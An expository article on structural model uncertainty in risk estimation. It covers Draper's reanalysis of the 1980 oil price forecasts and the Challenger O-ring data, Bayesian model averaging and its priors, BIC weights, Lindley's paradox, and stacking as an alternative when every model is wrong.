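# Structural model uncertainty: Bayesian model averaging, multi-model ensembles and expert-weighted models

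## What structural uncertainty is

A quantitative estimate of risk usually comes from a model, which is a set of equations or a diagram of causes and effects that turns data and assumptions into a forecast or a probability. Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the numbers in a model whose form the analyst takes as given, and analysts routinely allow for it by putting ranges on those numbers. Structural uncertainty is doubt about which causes, links and equations the model should contain. For example, the model may lack a cause that matters, or have a straight line where the real relationship bends. Statisticians, climate scientists and the engineers who assess earthquake and reactor hazards have all developed ways of allowing for structural uncertainty, and they disagree about which are sound.

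### The price of oil in 1986

The statistician David Draper, in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty* (1995), based much of his case for accounting for structural uncertainty on an oil price forecast. In 1980 a working group of 43 economists and energy experts at Stanford University set out to forecast the price from 1981 to 2020. For their study, the Energy Modeling Forum's *EMF 6 World Oil* (1982), they ran ten leading econometric models under twelve scenarios, each a set of assumptions about inputs such as supply, demand and economic growth. The "reference" scenario was meant as a plausible median case, and the other eleven explored departures from it, such as slow growth or a supply disruption.

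Under the reference scenario, the ten forecasts for 1986 average about $39 a barrel, and their spread implies a 90% band of roughly $27 to $51. The actual price was about $13. The band is Draper's reconstruction, and the working group had warned readers not to treat the reference scenario as its forecast. But the group also concluded that most of the uncertainty was about how fast prices would rise, with little about whether they would. Draper cites an estimate that governments and companies invested $500 billion worldwide in the early 1980s based on forecasts like these.

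In *Lessons from the 1986 Oil Price Collapse*, Dermot Gately (1986) attributed the collapse to a decision by Saudi Arabia and some of its neighbors to increase their market share. The ten models had no obvious place for such a decision. In all of them, OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, made up the difference between world demand and what other producers supplied. In most, OPEC set its price by a rule based on how much of its capacity was in use, and in nine, its capacity stayed at 34 million barrels a day. No model produced a lower price in 2000 than in 1980 under any scenario.

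### Structure and parameters

Draper writes a model as a pair, M = (S, θ), where S is the structural assumptions and θ is the parameters. In the oil models, OPEC's pricing rule is part of S, while how much demand falls when the price rises by one percent is part of θ. A parameter has meaning only within its structure. For example, one can estimate OPEC's target rate of capacity use if OPEC follows such a target, but in one of the ten models OPEC instead maximizes its wealth over time, so there is no target rate to estimate.

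The oil study shows the effect of model structure unusually clearly because the working group gave the models common values for economic growth, the size of the oil resource, the cost of alternative energy and the response of demand to price. Gately reports that price forecasts for 2000 under a typical scenario still ranged from $40 to $80. Much of that range must come from differences in the models' equations.

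Common statistical practice hides this kind of spread. An analyst searches the data for the structure that fits best, then computes the uncertainty as if that structure were known to be correct. Draper objects that the search itself is a sign of doubt about the structure, which the final uncertainty band then omits.

*An Overview of Structural Model Uncertainty* (Oakley, 2009) defines structural error for deterministic models, which return one output for each set of inputs. Suppose an analyst knew the true values X of all the inputs. The model η would return η(X), and any difference between η(X) and the real quantity Y* would be structural error, because the inputs are all correct. Analysts often draw a large sample of input values from a probability distribution and run the model on each. This measures their uncertainty about η(X), but it gives no information about the difference between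 η(X) and Y*, however large the sample.

In the published discussion of Draper's paper, John Pratt of Harvard thought that structural and parametric uncertainty differ only in analytical form, and Draper agreed. Oakley gives a simple example. One model has a patient's response depend on age and another does not, but an analyst can write both as a single model in which the coefficient on age has some probability of being exactly zero. The choice between structures then becomes uncertainty about the value of a parameter. The distinction still matters a good deal in practice, because the ranges analysts put on the numbers in their equations don't cover equations that nobody wrote down. There is also no obvious numerical scale running from a cartel that props up the price to one whose largest member fights for market share.

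### Scenario, model and prediction

Draper separates three sources of uncertainty in the oil forecast, a division that goes back to *A Research Agenda for Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty* (Draper, Hodges and colleagues, 1987). Scenario uncertainty concerns the inputs, such as how fast the world economy would grow, which nobody knew in 1980. Model uncertainty concerns how to turn a given set of inputs into a price. Predictive uncertainty is the scatter of actual prices around the forecast that remains even when both the scenario and the model are right. The band of $27 to $51 reflects only model uncertainty under one scenario, so anyone who relied on it was in effect giving the other eleven scenarios a weight of zero.

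Structural failure explains only part of this case. Hillard Huntington reviewed the forecasts made in 1980 in *Oil Price Forecasting in the 1980s* (1994) and found that most of the error through 1986 came from the assumed growth of national incomes and from supply outside the cartel. Mistakes in how the modelers had specified the adjustment of demand to price became a particular problem only after 1986. By that account, the $13 surprise came largely from the inputs. But the line between an input and a structure depends on the model, because one modeler may assume a quantity that another computes. Gately attributes the error about non-OPEC supply partly to the judgments of the individual modelers, nearly all of whom were too pessimistic about it, which places that error inside the models.

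### The mixture formula

If several models deserve some credence, the natural step is to average over them. Give each model i a weight wᵢ, with the weights summing to one, and let Pᵢ be the probability that model i assigns to the event. Then

P(event) = w₁P₁(event) + w₂P₂(event) + … + wₖPₖ(event).

The formula is the same whether the weights come from data, from a record of past predictions or from expert judgment. Choosing a single best model is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

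For rare events, most of the averaged probability can come from a model that the analyst thinks is probably wrong. If one model with a weight of 0.9 gives an accident a probability of 0.001, and a second with a weight of 0.1 gives it 0.1, the mixture is 0.0009 + 0.01, or about 0.011. The second model contributes more than nine-tenths of that, so a small change in its weight changes the estimate almost in proportion. Dropping it would cut the estimate by a factor of about eleven.

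For a quantity such as a price, the same averaging splits the uncertainty into parts. Let model i have mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ² (the variance is the square of the standard deviation), and let μ be the weighted average of the means. Then

total variance = Σ wᵢσᵢ² + Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − μ)².

The sum on the left is the within-model variance, the average uncertainty that would remain if each model were correct. The sum on the right is the between-model variance, which comes from differences between the models' forecasts. Suppose two models with equal weight forecast $30 and $50, each with a standard deviation of $5. The within-model variance is 25 and the between-model variance is 100, so the combined standard deviation is about $11, more than twice that of either model alone. An analyst who picks one model sets the between-model term to zero. The term is also zero when all the models give the same forecast,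 even if that forecast is wrong.

Draper applied the split to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. The forecast temperature for the launch was 31°F, and no shuttle had flown below 53°F. The managers needed to know, among other things, how likely the cold was to erode the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. Draper fitted six structures to the record of 23 earlier flights. The five that included some effect of temperature gave virtually the same expected damage over the range of temperatures in the record, but at 31°F their mean probabilities of erosion ran from 0.54 to 0.97. The variance of the combined estimate was 0.0473, of which 0.0338 was within models and 0.0135 between them. An earlier analysis, which relied on a single curve, had a variance of 0.028. That curve fitted the data well, but a good fit did not show which curve to trust at temperatures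 outside the data.

### The oil forecast recalculated

For oil the split has three terms, one for each source of uncertainty. Draper gave the reference scenario a weight of 0.32 and each of the others 0.08 or 0.04, depending on how many unusual conditions it required at the same time. The ten econometric models had equal weights. The working group had not estimated predictive error, so in the version reported most fully, Draper assumed that its standard deviation was 25% of each forecast.

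The combined distribution for 1986 has a mean of about $46 and a standard deviation of about $30. Its variance is 895, of which scenarios contribute 354 (about 40%), models 363 (about 40%) and prediction 178 (about 20%). Under the reference scenario alone, the standard deviation across models is $8, a variance of only 64.

Those shares depend heavily on a few assumptions. The prediction term grows with the square of the assumed percentage, and Draper considered values from 5% to 30%, which would put the term between about 7 and about 255. Much of the rest comes from a single scenario, which combined a sudden drop in OPEC's production with demand that barely responds to price and had an average forecast of $121. This scenario has a weight of only 0.04, but a recalculation from Draper's table shows that it contributes about 225 of the 354 and about 180 of the 363.

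The band therefore widened mostly at the top. Its median is $39, its 5% point is $20 and its 95% point is $92. But the actual price was $13, just below the new distribution's 1% point of about $14. The density at $13 is about one-eighteenth of its peak. The reanalysis still made this outcome very unlikely but didn't exclude it, whereas anyone who planned on $27 to $51 had excluded it. The mean also moved from $39 to $46, further from the actual price.

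Draper points out that one of the neglected scenarios, the "optimistic" one, resembled what happened, with reduced demand, a technological breakthrough and expanded OPEC capacity. But its average forecast for 1986 was $29, with a standard deviation across models of $5, so the actual price of $13 was still about three standard deviations below the forecast. The mixture probably covers $13 mainly because of the predictive error that Draper assumed. Draper argues that decision makers would have hedged more if they had seen the wider distribution, and that all the information it required was available in 1980. That seems right, although much of the hedging would have been against expensive oil.

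### M-closed and M-open

Whether a weight can be the probability that a model is true depends on the list of models. The statisticians Bernardo and Smith called the case M-closed if the true process is one of the models on the list, although nobody knows which, and M-open if it is not. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, add an M-complete case, in which a true model exists off the list but the analyst works with the listed models because they are easier to compute or explain. They keep "M-open" for the case in which the analyst knows that the truth is off the list and cannot write it down. Usage is not settled, as *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators* (2024) acknowledges, but for most purposes it is enough to ask whether the truth is on the list.

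If the true model is on the list, the mixture formula is ordinary probability theory and wᵢ is the probability of model i. If it is not, Oakley holds that a model's probability has no meaning, since the analyst already believes every model is false. The formula can still be calculated, but the weights need some other justification, such as the accuracy of the combined forecast. The ten oil models look like an M-open set, one that doesn't include the true model. All of them treated OPEC as the residual supplier, so no choice of weights could have introduced a Saudi decision to stop filling that role.

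Analysts handle structural uncertainty in several ways. Bayesian model averaging weights each model by its probability given the data, whereas stacking chooses the weights that make the combined forecast best on data held out from fitting. Seismic and nuclear engineers often ask experts for the weights, and climate scientists often run many models and give them equal weight. Another proposal adds a fallback estimate for the case in which the main model is wrong. Some analysts decline to give a single number. In the discussion of Draper's paper, the statistician David Cox recalled a report that presented 11 forecasts of the AIDS epidemic with a careful qualitative commentary, and feared that adding prior probabilities would have given it "an air of bogus quantification." Draper replied that officials with a limited budget have to weigh the forecasts somehow, and will do it by intuition if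 the statistician doesn't assign probabilities. Much of the dispute is about whether agreement among models is a sign that they are right, whether evidence can be used to distinguish between them, and how often the truth lies outside all of them. People who agree on those points can still disagree about which average, if any, to base a decision on.

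## Weighting models by the evidence: Bayesian model averaging

Draper cites a simulation by Adams (1991) that measures how much p-values are distorted when an analyst picks the best-fitting structure and then ignores the search. Adams generated data in which the outcome had no relationship to any predictor, then applied 114 strategies for building a regression model, which differed in how they selected variables, transformed them and removed outliers. With such data, the p-value for the whole model (the probability of a fit at least that close when nothing is related) should average 0.5. Every strategy that used either of two standard procedures to select variables produced an average below 0.01, and the most opportunistic one produced an average well below 0.001. Draper found it "disquieting" that some of the worst strategies resembled ordinary textbook advice.

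Proponents of Bayesian model averaging (BMA) regard it as ordinary probability theory. An analyst who is unsure of a parameter averages over its possible values, weighting each by its probability given the data. Steel (2018), in *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics*, argues that an unknown model calls for the same treatment. Steel accepts that choosing one model may be right if the question is which model is true, but sees no reason to rely on a single model for most practical questions, which concern something every model can estimate, such as the effect of primary education on economic growth. Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, say that selecting one model does little harm when it has nearly all the probability, or when the leading models give similar answers. Otherwise, selection leads to decisions that are "more risky than one thinks they are," as Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues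 (1999) warned in the tutorial *Bayesian model averaging*.

### The algorithm

The analyst lists the models M₁, …, M_K and gives each a prior probability P(Mₖ), along with a prior distribution for its parameters θₖ. The next step is to compute each model's marginal likelihood, the probability it gave to the observed data D, averaged over the prior parameter values:

P(D | Mₖ) = ∫ P(D | θₖ, Mₖ) P(θₖ | Mₖ) dθₖ.

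Multiplying by the prior probabilities and normalizing gives the weights:

P(Mₖ | D) = P(D | Mₖ) P(Mₖ) / Σⱼ P(D | Mⱼ) P(Mⱼ).

These take the place of the wᵢ in the mixture formula, and the analyst averages the models' predictions.

The Bayes factor is the ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods. Multiplying the prior odds by the Bayes factor gives the posterior odds. Kass and Raftery suggest that a factor below 3 is hardly worth mentioning, 3 to 20 is positive evidence, 20 to 150 is strong and anything above 150 is very strong.

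One of their examples uses only two models, fitted to data on 441 Irish pupils who entered second-level education, of whom 230 completed it. The models estimate how much better the odds of finishing were at academic schools than at vocational schools for pupils of high social class and high ability. They differ only in the curve that converts a pupil's characteristics into a probability. Under the logistic curve, the odds are about 23 times better (95% interval 10 to 52). Under the complementary log-log curve, they are about 94 times better (24 to 338). The Bayes factor is 3.7 in favor of the second curve, so with equal priors its weight is about 0.79. The mixture has a median of 77 and an interval of 13 to 314. An analyst who used only the better-supported curve would have treated any figure below 24 as very unlikely, although the logistic curve gives such figures about an even chance.

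A Bayes factor compares models only with each other. Data on high ozone readings in Houston supported an abrupt drop in their frequency 135 times as strongly as a gradual decline, but only 2.75 times as strongly as no change. A later analysis suggested that new measuring instruments rather than cleaner air might have caused the drop, and none of the three models distinguished between those explanations.

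The list of models is therefore a strong assumption, and Draper shows that more data can't make it unnecessary. Ten yes-or-no outcomes can occur in 1,024 sequences, so a fully general model has 1,023 free probabilities. The usual model, which assumes independent trials with a constant success rate, has one. As observations are added, the number of free probabilities in the general model grows exponentially, much faster than the information about which structure is right, so an analyst has to give most conceivable structures a prior of zero. Draper advises starting from one plausible structure and expanding it in the directions that the context or the data suggest.

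### Why needless flexibility costs a model weight

Suppose one model fixes a coin's probability of heads at 0.5, while another allows any value from 0 to 1, with a uniform prior. For ten tosses, the flexible model gives every number of heads from zero to ten the same probability, 1/11 or about 0.091. The fair-coin model gives five heads a probability of 0.246 and nine heads 0.0098. If five heads come up, the Bayes factor is 2.7 in favor of the fair coin. The flexible model fits just as well with the probability set to 0.5, but it spread its probability over results that didn't occur. If nine heads come up, the Bayes factor is 9.3 in favor of the flexible model.

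Averaging over the prior penalizes complexity, so no separate penalty is needed. It also allows data to support the simpler model, whereas a significance test can only fail to reject it. Kass and Raftery report an analysis of 380 games played by Vinnie Johnson, a basketball player with a reputation for shooting in streaks. The data supported a constant shooting rate about 59 times as strongly as a model in which the rate varied between games with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, but only about 6 times as strongly as a model with a standard deviation of 3.5 points.

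The marginal likelihood also measures how well a model predicts the data in sequence. It equals the probability the model assigned to the first observation, times the probability it assigned to the second after being updated on the first, and so on. The logarithm of the Bayes factor is therefore the difference between two models' total log scores for predicting the data one case at a time, an interpretation that doesn't require either model to be true. But the earliest predictions depend almost entirely on the prior on the parameters, so a poor prior can greatly reduce a good model's weight.

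### Weights from the BIC

The integral for the marginal likelihood often has no exact solution. The most common shortcut is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Gideon Schwarz derived in 1978:

BIC = −2 log L̂ + d log n.

Here L̂ is the highest likelihood the model reaches for any parameter values, d is the number of parameters and n is the number of observations. The approximate weight of model k is proportional to P(Mₖ) exp(−BICₖ/2), so a lower BIC gives a model more weight. An extra parameter lowers the BIC only if it multiplies the maximum likelihood by more than √n, which is a factor of 10 with 100 observations.

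Suppose three models with equal priors have BICs of 100, 102 and 106, and give different probabilities for an accident.

| BIC | exp(−(BIC − 100)/2) | Weight | Accident probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.705 | 2% | 1.4% |
| 102 | 0.368 | 0.260 | 10% | 2.6% |
| 106 | 0.050 | 0.035 | 40% | 1.4% |

The weighted average is about 5.4%, nearly three times the best model's estimate. The model with a weight of 0.035 contributes as much to that average as the best model does.

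The approximation is rough. Kass and Raftery note that its relative error generally doesn't shrink to zero even in very large samples, though the approximation usually indicates the strength of the evidence well enough. It can be very poor when the models differ by many parameters. The choice of n also needs care, because in a survival study, for example, n may be the number of deaths, which can be far smaller than the number of patients.

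### Searching large sets of models

With k candidate predictors, there are 2ᵏ possible regressions. Thirteen predictors give 8,192, which a computer can easily enumerate, but the 41 in one standard dataset on economic growth give about 2.2 trillion. *Bayesian Model Averaging for Linear Regression Models* (Raftery, Madigan and Hoeting, 1997) presents two ways to avoid enumerating them all, Occam's window and Markov chain Monte Carlo model composition.

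Occam's window averages over only a small set of models. It drops any model whose posterior probability is less than a set fraction of the best model's, often one-twentieth. A stricter version also drops any model that contains a simpler and more probable one as a special case. Typically 25 or fewer models remain, and sometimes only one or two. Wang's course-notes chapter *第十一章 贝叶斯模型平均* describes a study of crime rates in 47 US states with 15 predictors, in which 51 of the 32,768 possible models pass the first rule and 14 pass both.

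This can be a poor trade-off when estimating risk. In the three-model example, the model with a BIC of 106 has just under one-twentieth of the best model's probability, so the first rule drops it and the accident estimate falls from 5.4% to 4.2%. If the second model contains the first as a special case, the stricter version drops the second model too, and the estimate falls to 2%.

The other method takes a random walk through the models. At each step, the computer proposes a model that differs from the current one by one variable. If the proposed model is more probable given the data, the walk moves there. If it is less probable, the walk moves there with a probability equal to the proposed model's probability divided by the current model's, and otherwise stays where it is. This ratio can be computed without summing over all the models. In the long run, the share of steps spent at each model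 approaches its weight. The method's developers reported that 10,000 steps or fewer are usually adequate, although a model with a weight of 0.001 would get only about ten visits in 10,000 steps. Kass and Raftery report that the random walk predicted better than Occam's window but took more computing and was harder to interpret.

### Tests on held-out data

If the models and priors are right, averaging is guaranteed to predict better in expectation than any one of the models, as measured by the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome. Hoeting and colleagues tested whether this advantage appears with real data.

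One test used a Mayo Clinic trial of a drug for primary biliary cirrhosis, a liver disease. Sroka, Lee and colleagues (2006) summarize the design and results in *A brief overview of Bayesian Model Averaging*. Removing eight patients with missing data left 304, of whom 123 had died. The candidate predictors were the treatment and 14 other variables. With all the data, the most probable model had only 17% of the total probability, and a model published by other researchers had 5%.

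The team then split the patients at random into two groups with about 61 deaths each, built the models on one group and scored their predictions on the other. BMA scored 217.1 (lower is better). A model chosen by stepwise selection, which removes variables one at a time, scored 220.7, and the single most probable model scored 221.6. BMA assigned about 6% more probability to each death in the test group, on average, than the stepwise model did. BMA also sorted patients by risk somewhat better. Of the 53 patients it placed in the high-risk group, 81% died, compared with 75% of the 57 in the stepwise model's group and 72% of the 64 in the most probable model's.

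In a comment published with the tutorial, Draper gave standard errors of 5 or 6 percentage points for those death rates and called the result "hardly a rousing victory for BMA." Draper expected that repeating the random split many times would show a statistically significant difference, but not a large one in practice.

The other test involved predicting body fat from 13 measurements, such as weight and abdominal circumference. Wang reports that the team fitted all 8,192 possible regressions to data from 142 people and made predictions for another 109. BMA's 90% intervals contained 90.8% of the actual values, while the intervals from models picked by three standard selection methods contained less than 85%. Splitting the data differently changed which models the methods picked, but the conclusion was much the same.

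Draper proposed a simpler alternative to BMA, using all 13 measurements without selecting among them. Its intervals covered 86.4% of the test cases, with a standard error of 3.3 points, which was better than the selected models but short of BMA. On simulated data with the same statistical properties and ten times as many people, its intervals covered 89.2%. The only obvious sign Draper knew of that BMA would bring a large gain was a low ratio of observations to predictors.

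Volinsky, Madigan and colleagues (1997) also found, in *Bayesian Model Averaging in Proportional Hazard Models*, that BMA predicted strokes better than standard model selection and better identified the people at high risk. According to Kass and Raftery, the gain from averaging was larger than the differences between good individual models in several datasets. The evidence supports a real but often modest improvement. That evidence comes from outcomes common enough to count in a test group, and mostly from models that differ in which variables they include, so an accident model that lacks a mechanism is a harder case.

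### Uses in economics

Averaging should help most when there are many theories and few cases to test them on, as when economists compare countries. Steel describes a dispute over why some countries are richer than others. Two influential papers concluded that the quality of institutions was the only robust cause of development, and another found that trade was the dominant cause. Each considered a limited set of models, and later studies that used BMA over a wider set found that institutions, trade and geography all mattered. Economists have also used BMA to reexamine whether natural resources hold back growth and which warning signs precede an economic crisis.

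Sometimes the spread between models is more informative than any average. Durlauf and colleagues built 20 models of how capital punishment affects murder rates in the United States. The models differed in whether the regression was linear or logistic, how they measured the chances of a death sentence and an execution, whether they allowed for differences between states, and how they treated cases with no murders. The estimated number of lives saved per execution ranged from −63.6 to 20.9. Steel says this evidence was critical to a National Academy of Sciences report, which concluded there was no evidence for or against a deterrent effect.

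### Prior weights and near-duplicate models

Giving every model the same prior probability can imply strong beliefs about model size, even though it looks neutral. With 41 possible predictors, equal priors are equivalent to tossing a fair coin to decide whether to include each one, so the expected number of predictors is 20.5. Models with fewer than 10 or more than 31 predictors together have almost no prior probability. A beta-binomial prior avoids this by treating the chance of including a predictor as unknown. In its simplest form, it gives every model size the same total probability and divides that equally among the models of that size.

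*Effect of Model Space Priors on Statistical Inference with Model Uncertainty* (Porwal and Raftery, 2022) compared eight priors over models, each combined with three priors over parameters, in simulations based on 14 real datasets. Beta-binomial priors did best on average across estimation, inference and prediction, ahead of equal prior weights. Some recently proposed priors that penalize complexity more heavily did relatively poorly. The comparison assumes that one of the candidate models is true, so it can't show which prior is best when none of them is true.

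Equal priors also give extra weight to duplicated models. If someone adds nine trivial variants of the third model in the accident example, each with a BIC of 106 and an accident probability of 40%, the ten versions together have a weight of 0.27, up from 0.035 for the original alone. The averaged estimate rises from 5.4% to 13.7% without any new evidence about accidents. The statistician Edward George called this problem dilution, because similar models take probability from the distinct ones.

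George's remedy, proposed in another comment on the tutorial, is a "dilution prior," which divides one share of prior probability among a group of similar models. George also pointed out that similar models cause the opposite problem in Occam's window. The window can drop a large group of them entirely if the group has substantial total probability but each member has little, whereas a random walk through the models would tend to visit the group.

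Deciding which models count as duplicates takes judgment. Hoeting and colleagues replied with an example in which two predictors are highly correlated but would affect the outcome through different mechanisms. Models with either predictor, both or neither are all plausible from the start. Two models can therefore make nearly the same predictions but offer different explanations, and whether they should share a weight depends on why the analyst included them.

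### Lindley's paradox and priors on parameters

The prior on a model's parameters can matter even more. Suppose one model sets an effect to exactly zero, and another gives it a normal prior centered on zero with standard deviation φ. The data yield an estimate with standard error s that lies z standard errors from zero. The Bayes factor in favor of an effect is

√(s² / (s² + φ²)) × exp[ (z²/2) × φ² / (s² + φ²) ].

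A z of 2.5 is significant in a conventional test, with a p-value of about 0.012. With the same data, the Bayes factor depends on φ. If φ equals s, it is about 3.4 in favor of an effect. If φ is 100 times s, it is about 4.4 in favor of no effect, and at 1,000 times s that rises to about 44. A very wide prior puts most of its probability on enormous effects, which the data rule out, so the average likelihood falls.

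A larger sample has the same result if z stays fixed, because s shrinks while φ doesn't. So a finding that is just significant in a very large sample can be evidence for no effect. This is Lindley's paradox. The version in which the prior widens is sometimes called Bartlett's paradox. An analyst who chooses an extremely wide prior to be neutral in effect favors the simpler model.

A large sample makes the prior almost irrelevant to estimating a parameter within one model, but the prior density near the estimate still multiplies the Bayes factor, however large the sample. This is why Steel warns that the sensitivity of model weights to priors doesn't vanish with more data. The sensitivity matters less when the evidence strongly supports one model, since changing the prior density by a factor of ten won't reverse a Bayes factor of a million. Flat priors over an unlimited range cause a further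 problem because they are defined only up to an arbitrary constant, which remains in the Bayes factor if only one model has the parameter.

One remedy is to use part of the data to turn a vague prior into a usable one, then compute the Bayes factor from the rest. Kass and Raftery list partial and intrinsic Bayes factors, which are based on this idea. Another remedy is the unit information prior, which contains as much information as a single observation and leads to the BIC. Critics have objected that this prior is still too wide and so favors simple models. Hoeting and colleagues accept that it is conservative but see this as an advantage, because researchers can then be more confident in an effect that the BIC supports. They suggest reporting BIC results as a baseline alongside results from other priors.

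A third approach uses the data to help set the width of the prior, which can change the results considerably. In the growth data, which cover 72 countries, Steel reports that the most probable models had 5 to 10 predictors under most priors with a fixed width. When the width was treated as uncertain, the average model typically had 10 to 20.

The body-fat example was less sensitive to the choice of prior. R-bloggers' *Replicating the Body Fat Example from "Bayesian Model Averaging"* repeats the analysis with a slightly different prior on the coefficients. The posterior probability of the most probable model rose from 14% to 20%, while the probability that each measurement belongs in the model stayed close to the original. Using a software package's default priors, Wang found a 53% probability that wrist circumference belongs in the model, compared with 62% in the tutorial.

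## Weighting models by how well they predict: stacking and forecast combination

BMA weights a model by the probability that it is true. In a comment on the stacking paper by Yao and colleagues, Winkler, Jose and two other forecasting researchers say it is highly doubtful that a true model exists in most real situations. They prefer to treat models as sources of partial information worth combining. On that view, a model's weight should reflect how much it improves the accuracy of the combined forecast. A false model can therefore get a large weight, and a good model can get little if another model already supplies the same information.

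### BMA when every model is wrong

As data accumulate, BMA puts nearly all the weight on one model, even if none of the models is true and a blend of them would predict better. That model is the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, which is the expected loss in log score from using the model's distribution in place of the true one.

In an example from Yao and colleagues, the data come from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and standard deviation 1. The eight candidate models are normal distributions with the same standard deviation and whole-number means from 1 to 8. With equal priors, the log odds favoring mean 3 over mean 4 are n(3.5 − ȳ), where n is the number of observations and ȳ is their average. If the average is 3.4, ten observations give odds of 2.7 to 1 and 100 observations give about 22,000 to 1. Yet in large samples the best blend puts a weight of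 about 0.62 on the model with mean 3 and 0.38 on the model with mean 4, and it removes about six-sevenths of the loss from using mean 3 alone.

By the same formula, the log odds for mean 3 across samples of 100 observations have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 10. BMA therefore favors the worse model, mean 4, in about one sample in six, and by more than 20 to 1 in about one in ten. With 1,000 observations, it almost always favors mean 3. But if the true mean were 3.5, so that the two models were equally wrong, BMA would favor one or the other by more than 20 to 1 in about three-quarters of samples of 100, and in an even greater share of larger samples.

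Biologists who infer evolutionary trees from genetic data have long seen something similar. Their Bayesian methods often give a tree a probability of 100%, even when it is clearly wrong. Researchers at University College London and the Chinese Academy of Sciences offered an explanation. They found that when models are distinct and nearly equally wrong, Bayesian model selection can put total confidence in one model one time and in another the next. The academy's press release, *Bayesian model selection shows extremely polarized behavior when the models are wrong* (2018), compares this to a sage who is asked whether a gray world is black or white and confidently answers "black" one time and "white" the next.

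In *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020) looked for overconfidence in a well-known model of the economy by Smets and Wouters. Smets and Wouters had compared nine versions of the model and kept using their base version, which had a probability of 0.01, although another had a probability of 0.99. Oelrich's team resampled blocks of the data 1,000 times to approximate what other datasets might have shown. Some version had a probability above 0.99 in 35% of the resamples, but five different versions did so at least once.

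For linear regressions, Oelrich and colleagues derive how much the log Bayes factor varies from one dataset to another. It varies more when the models approximate the truth in very different ways, when they are flexible in ways they don't share, and when they understate the noise in the data. Regressions that differ by a few variables overlap a lot, which may help explain why BMA did well in the tests on liver disease and body fat. A small set of very different models is riskier, because the resulting probabilities are likely to be overconfident unless the analyst can fill in the space between the models. Some statisticians still recommend such a set because it covers the range of possibilities.

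### How stacking works

Stacking weights models by how accurately they predict held-out data. Wolpert proposed it in 1992 and Breiman developed it in 1996, both for forecasts of a single number. Yao and colleagues extended it to whole probability distributions.

The analyst leaves out observation i, fits each model k to the rest of the data, and records the probability (or density) pₖ,₋ᵢ that the model gives to the omitted observation. After doing this for all n observations, the analyst picks a scoring rule. It should be proper, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the distribution they actually believe. With the log score, the weights are the ones that maximize

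(1/n) Σᵢ log( Σₖ wₖ pₖ,₋ᵢ ), with every wₖ ≥ 0 and Σₖ wₖ = 1.

The set of allowed weights is called the simplex. The final forecast averages the models with the chosen weights, after refitting each model to all the data.

Suppose two models with no parameters to fit each predict the outcomes of ten cases. Model A gives the actual outcome a probability of 0.8 in six cases and 0.1 in the other four. Model B gives it a probability of 0.2 in those six cases and 0.6 in the other four.

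| | Weight on A | Weight on B | Total log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1 | 0 | −10.5 |
| B alone | 0 | 1 | −11.7 |
| Stacking | 0.59 | 0.41 | −8.3 |

With equal priors, BMA gives A a weight of 0.76. With 100 cases in the same proportions, BMA would favor A by about 100,000 to 1, but the stacking weights would be unchanged. BMA compares the models' total scores, so small differences add up. Stacking scores the blend in each case, and B improves the blend in the cases where A does badly.

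Leaving out each observation in turn would require fitting every model once per observation. As a shortcut, analysts usually fit each model once and draw many parameter values from its posterior. They then approximate the fit without a given observation by weighting each draw by one over the probability it gave to that observation. A few draws can have very large weights, so the software smooths the largest ones by fitting a Pareto distribution to them. If the distribution's estimated shape parameter exceeds 0.7, the approximation is unreliable and the analyst should refit the model without that observation. Yao and colleagues found that the shortcut worked poorly when there were fewer than five observations per parameter.

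Yao and colleagues also propose a faster method, Pseudo-BMA+. It replaces the marginal likelihood in BMA with the product of the leave-one-out probabilities, then averages the weights over many random reweightings of the data to move them away from 0 and 1. They recommend it when computing time is short, although stacking predicted better in their M-open simulations.

### Simulations and real data

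In one simulation, 15 predictors each had a weak effect on the outcome, and each of 15 models used only one of them, so none of the models was true. Yao and colleagues compared seven ways of choosing or combining the models, using samples of 5 to 200 observations and 100 repetitions, each with 200 test cases. Stacking had the best log score even in small samples. BMA did better than picking one model, but that advantage disappeared as the sample grew and BMA's weight concentrated on one model.

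In another simulation, the first model used one predictor, the next used two, and so on up to the true model with all 15. In large samples, BMA and selection by marginal likelihood were the only methods that failed to recover the true model, although BMA should have done well here. Yao's team attributed this to the priors on the coefficients. A commenter, Franck, tried a version of BMA that uses part of the data to reduce the influence of those priors and found no gain in predictive accuracy. Stacking was unstable in the smallest samples.

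Stacking also handles the near-duplicate models that distort BMA. When the team added copies of the model with mean 4 to the eight normal models, BMA gave that distribution more weight and predicted worse. Stacking's forecasts hardly changed, because adding a copy makes no new blends possible.

A real example concerns arsenic-contaminated wells in Bangladesh. The data cover 3,020 households, some of which had switched to a safer well. Eight models related switching to the distance to a safe well, the arsenic level and other variables. Most of the weight went to a model with flexible curves for distance and arsenic, but a plain logistic regression got 0.09. The plain model is a special case of the flexible one, so reading 0.09 as the probability that the plain model is right and the flexible one wrong makes little sense. The plain model received weight because the flexible model's curve had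 an odd shape at short distances, which combining the models partly corrected.

Stacking can also discard a variable that BMA keeps. In 94 observations of US Senate voting, two measures of how well voters' views matched the candidates' were highly correlated. A regression with both gave the "proximity" measure a coefficient of −3.05. Averaging over 48 regressions, none of which included both, shrank it to −0.22 with BMA and to zero with stacking. Yao and colleagues think the stacking result should be more reliable, but they didn't test either result on new elections.

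### Objections to stacking

In another comment on the paper, Grünwald and de Heide showed that stacking can overfit. In their simulation, half the observations were exactly (0, 0) and the rest were random noise around zero, so the right prediction was always zero. They fitted polynomials of degree 30 or lower to 50 observations. BMA favored the complicated polynomials and predicted large swings, and stacking did the same to a lesser degree. The predictions from a modified form of BMA, which raises the likelihood to a power below one, stayed close to zero. Stacking needed about 80 observations to match it, and ordinary BMA about 120. They kept only the runs with good software diagnostics, which they admit may have introduced bias.

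The log score causes the problem in this example because it can reward a model for the overall shape of its distribution even when its average prediction is bad. Yao and colleagues reply that stacking works with any scoring rule, and that the analyst should choose one that suits the purpose.

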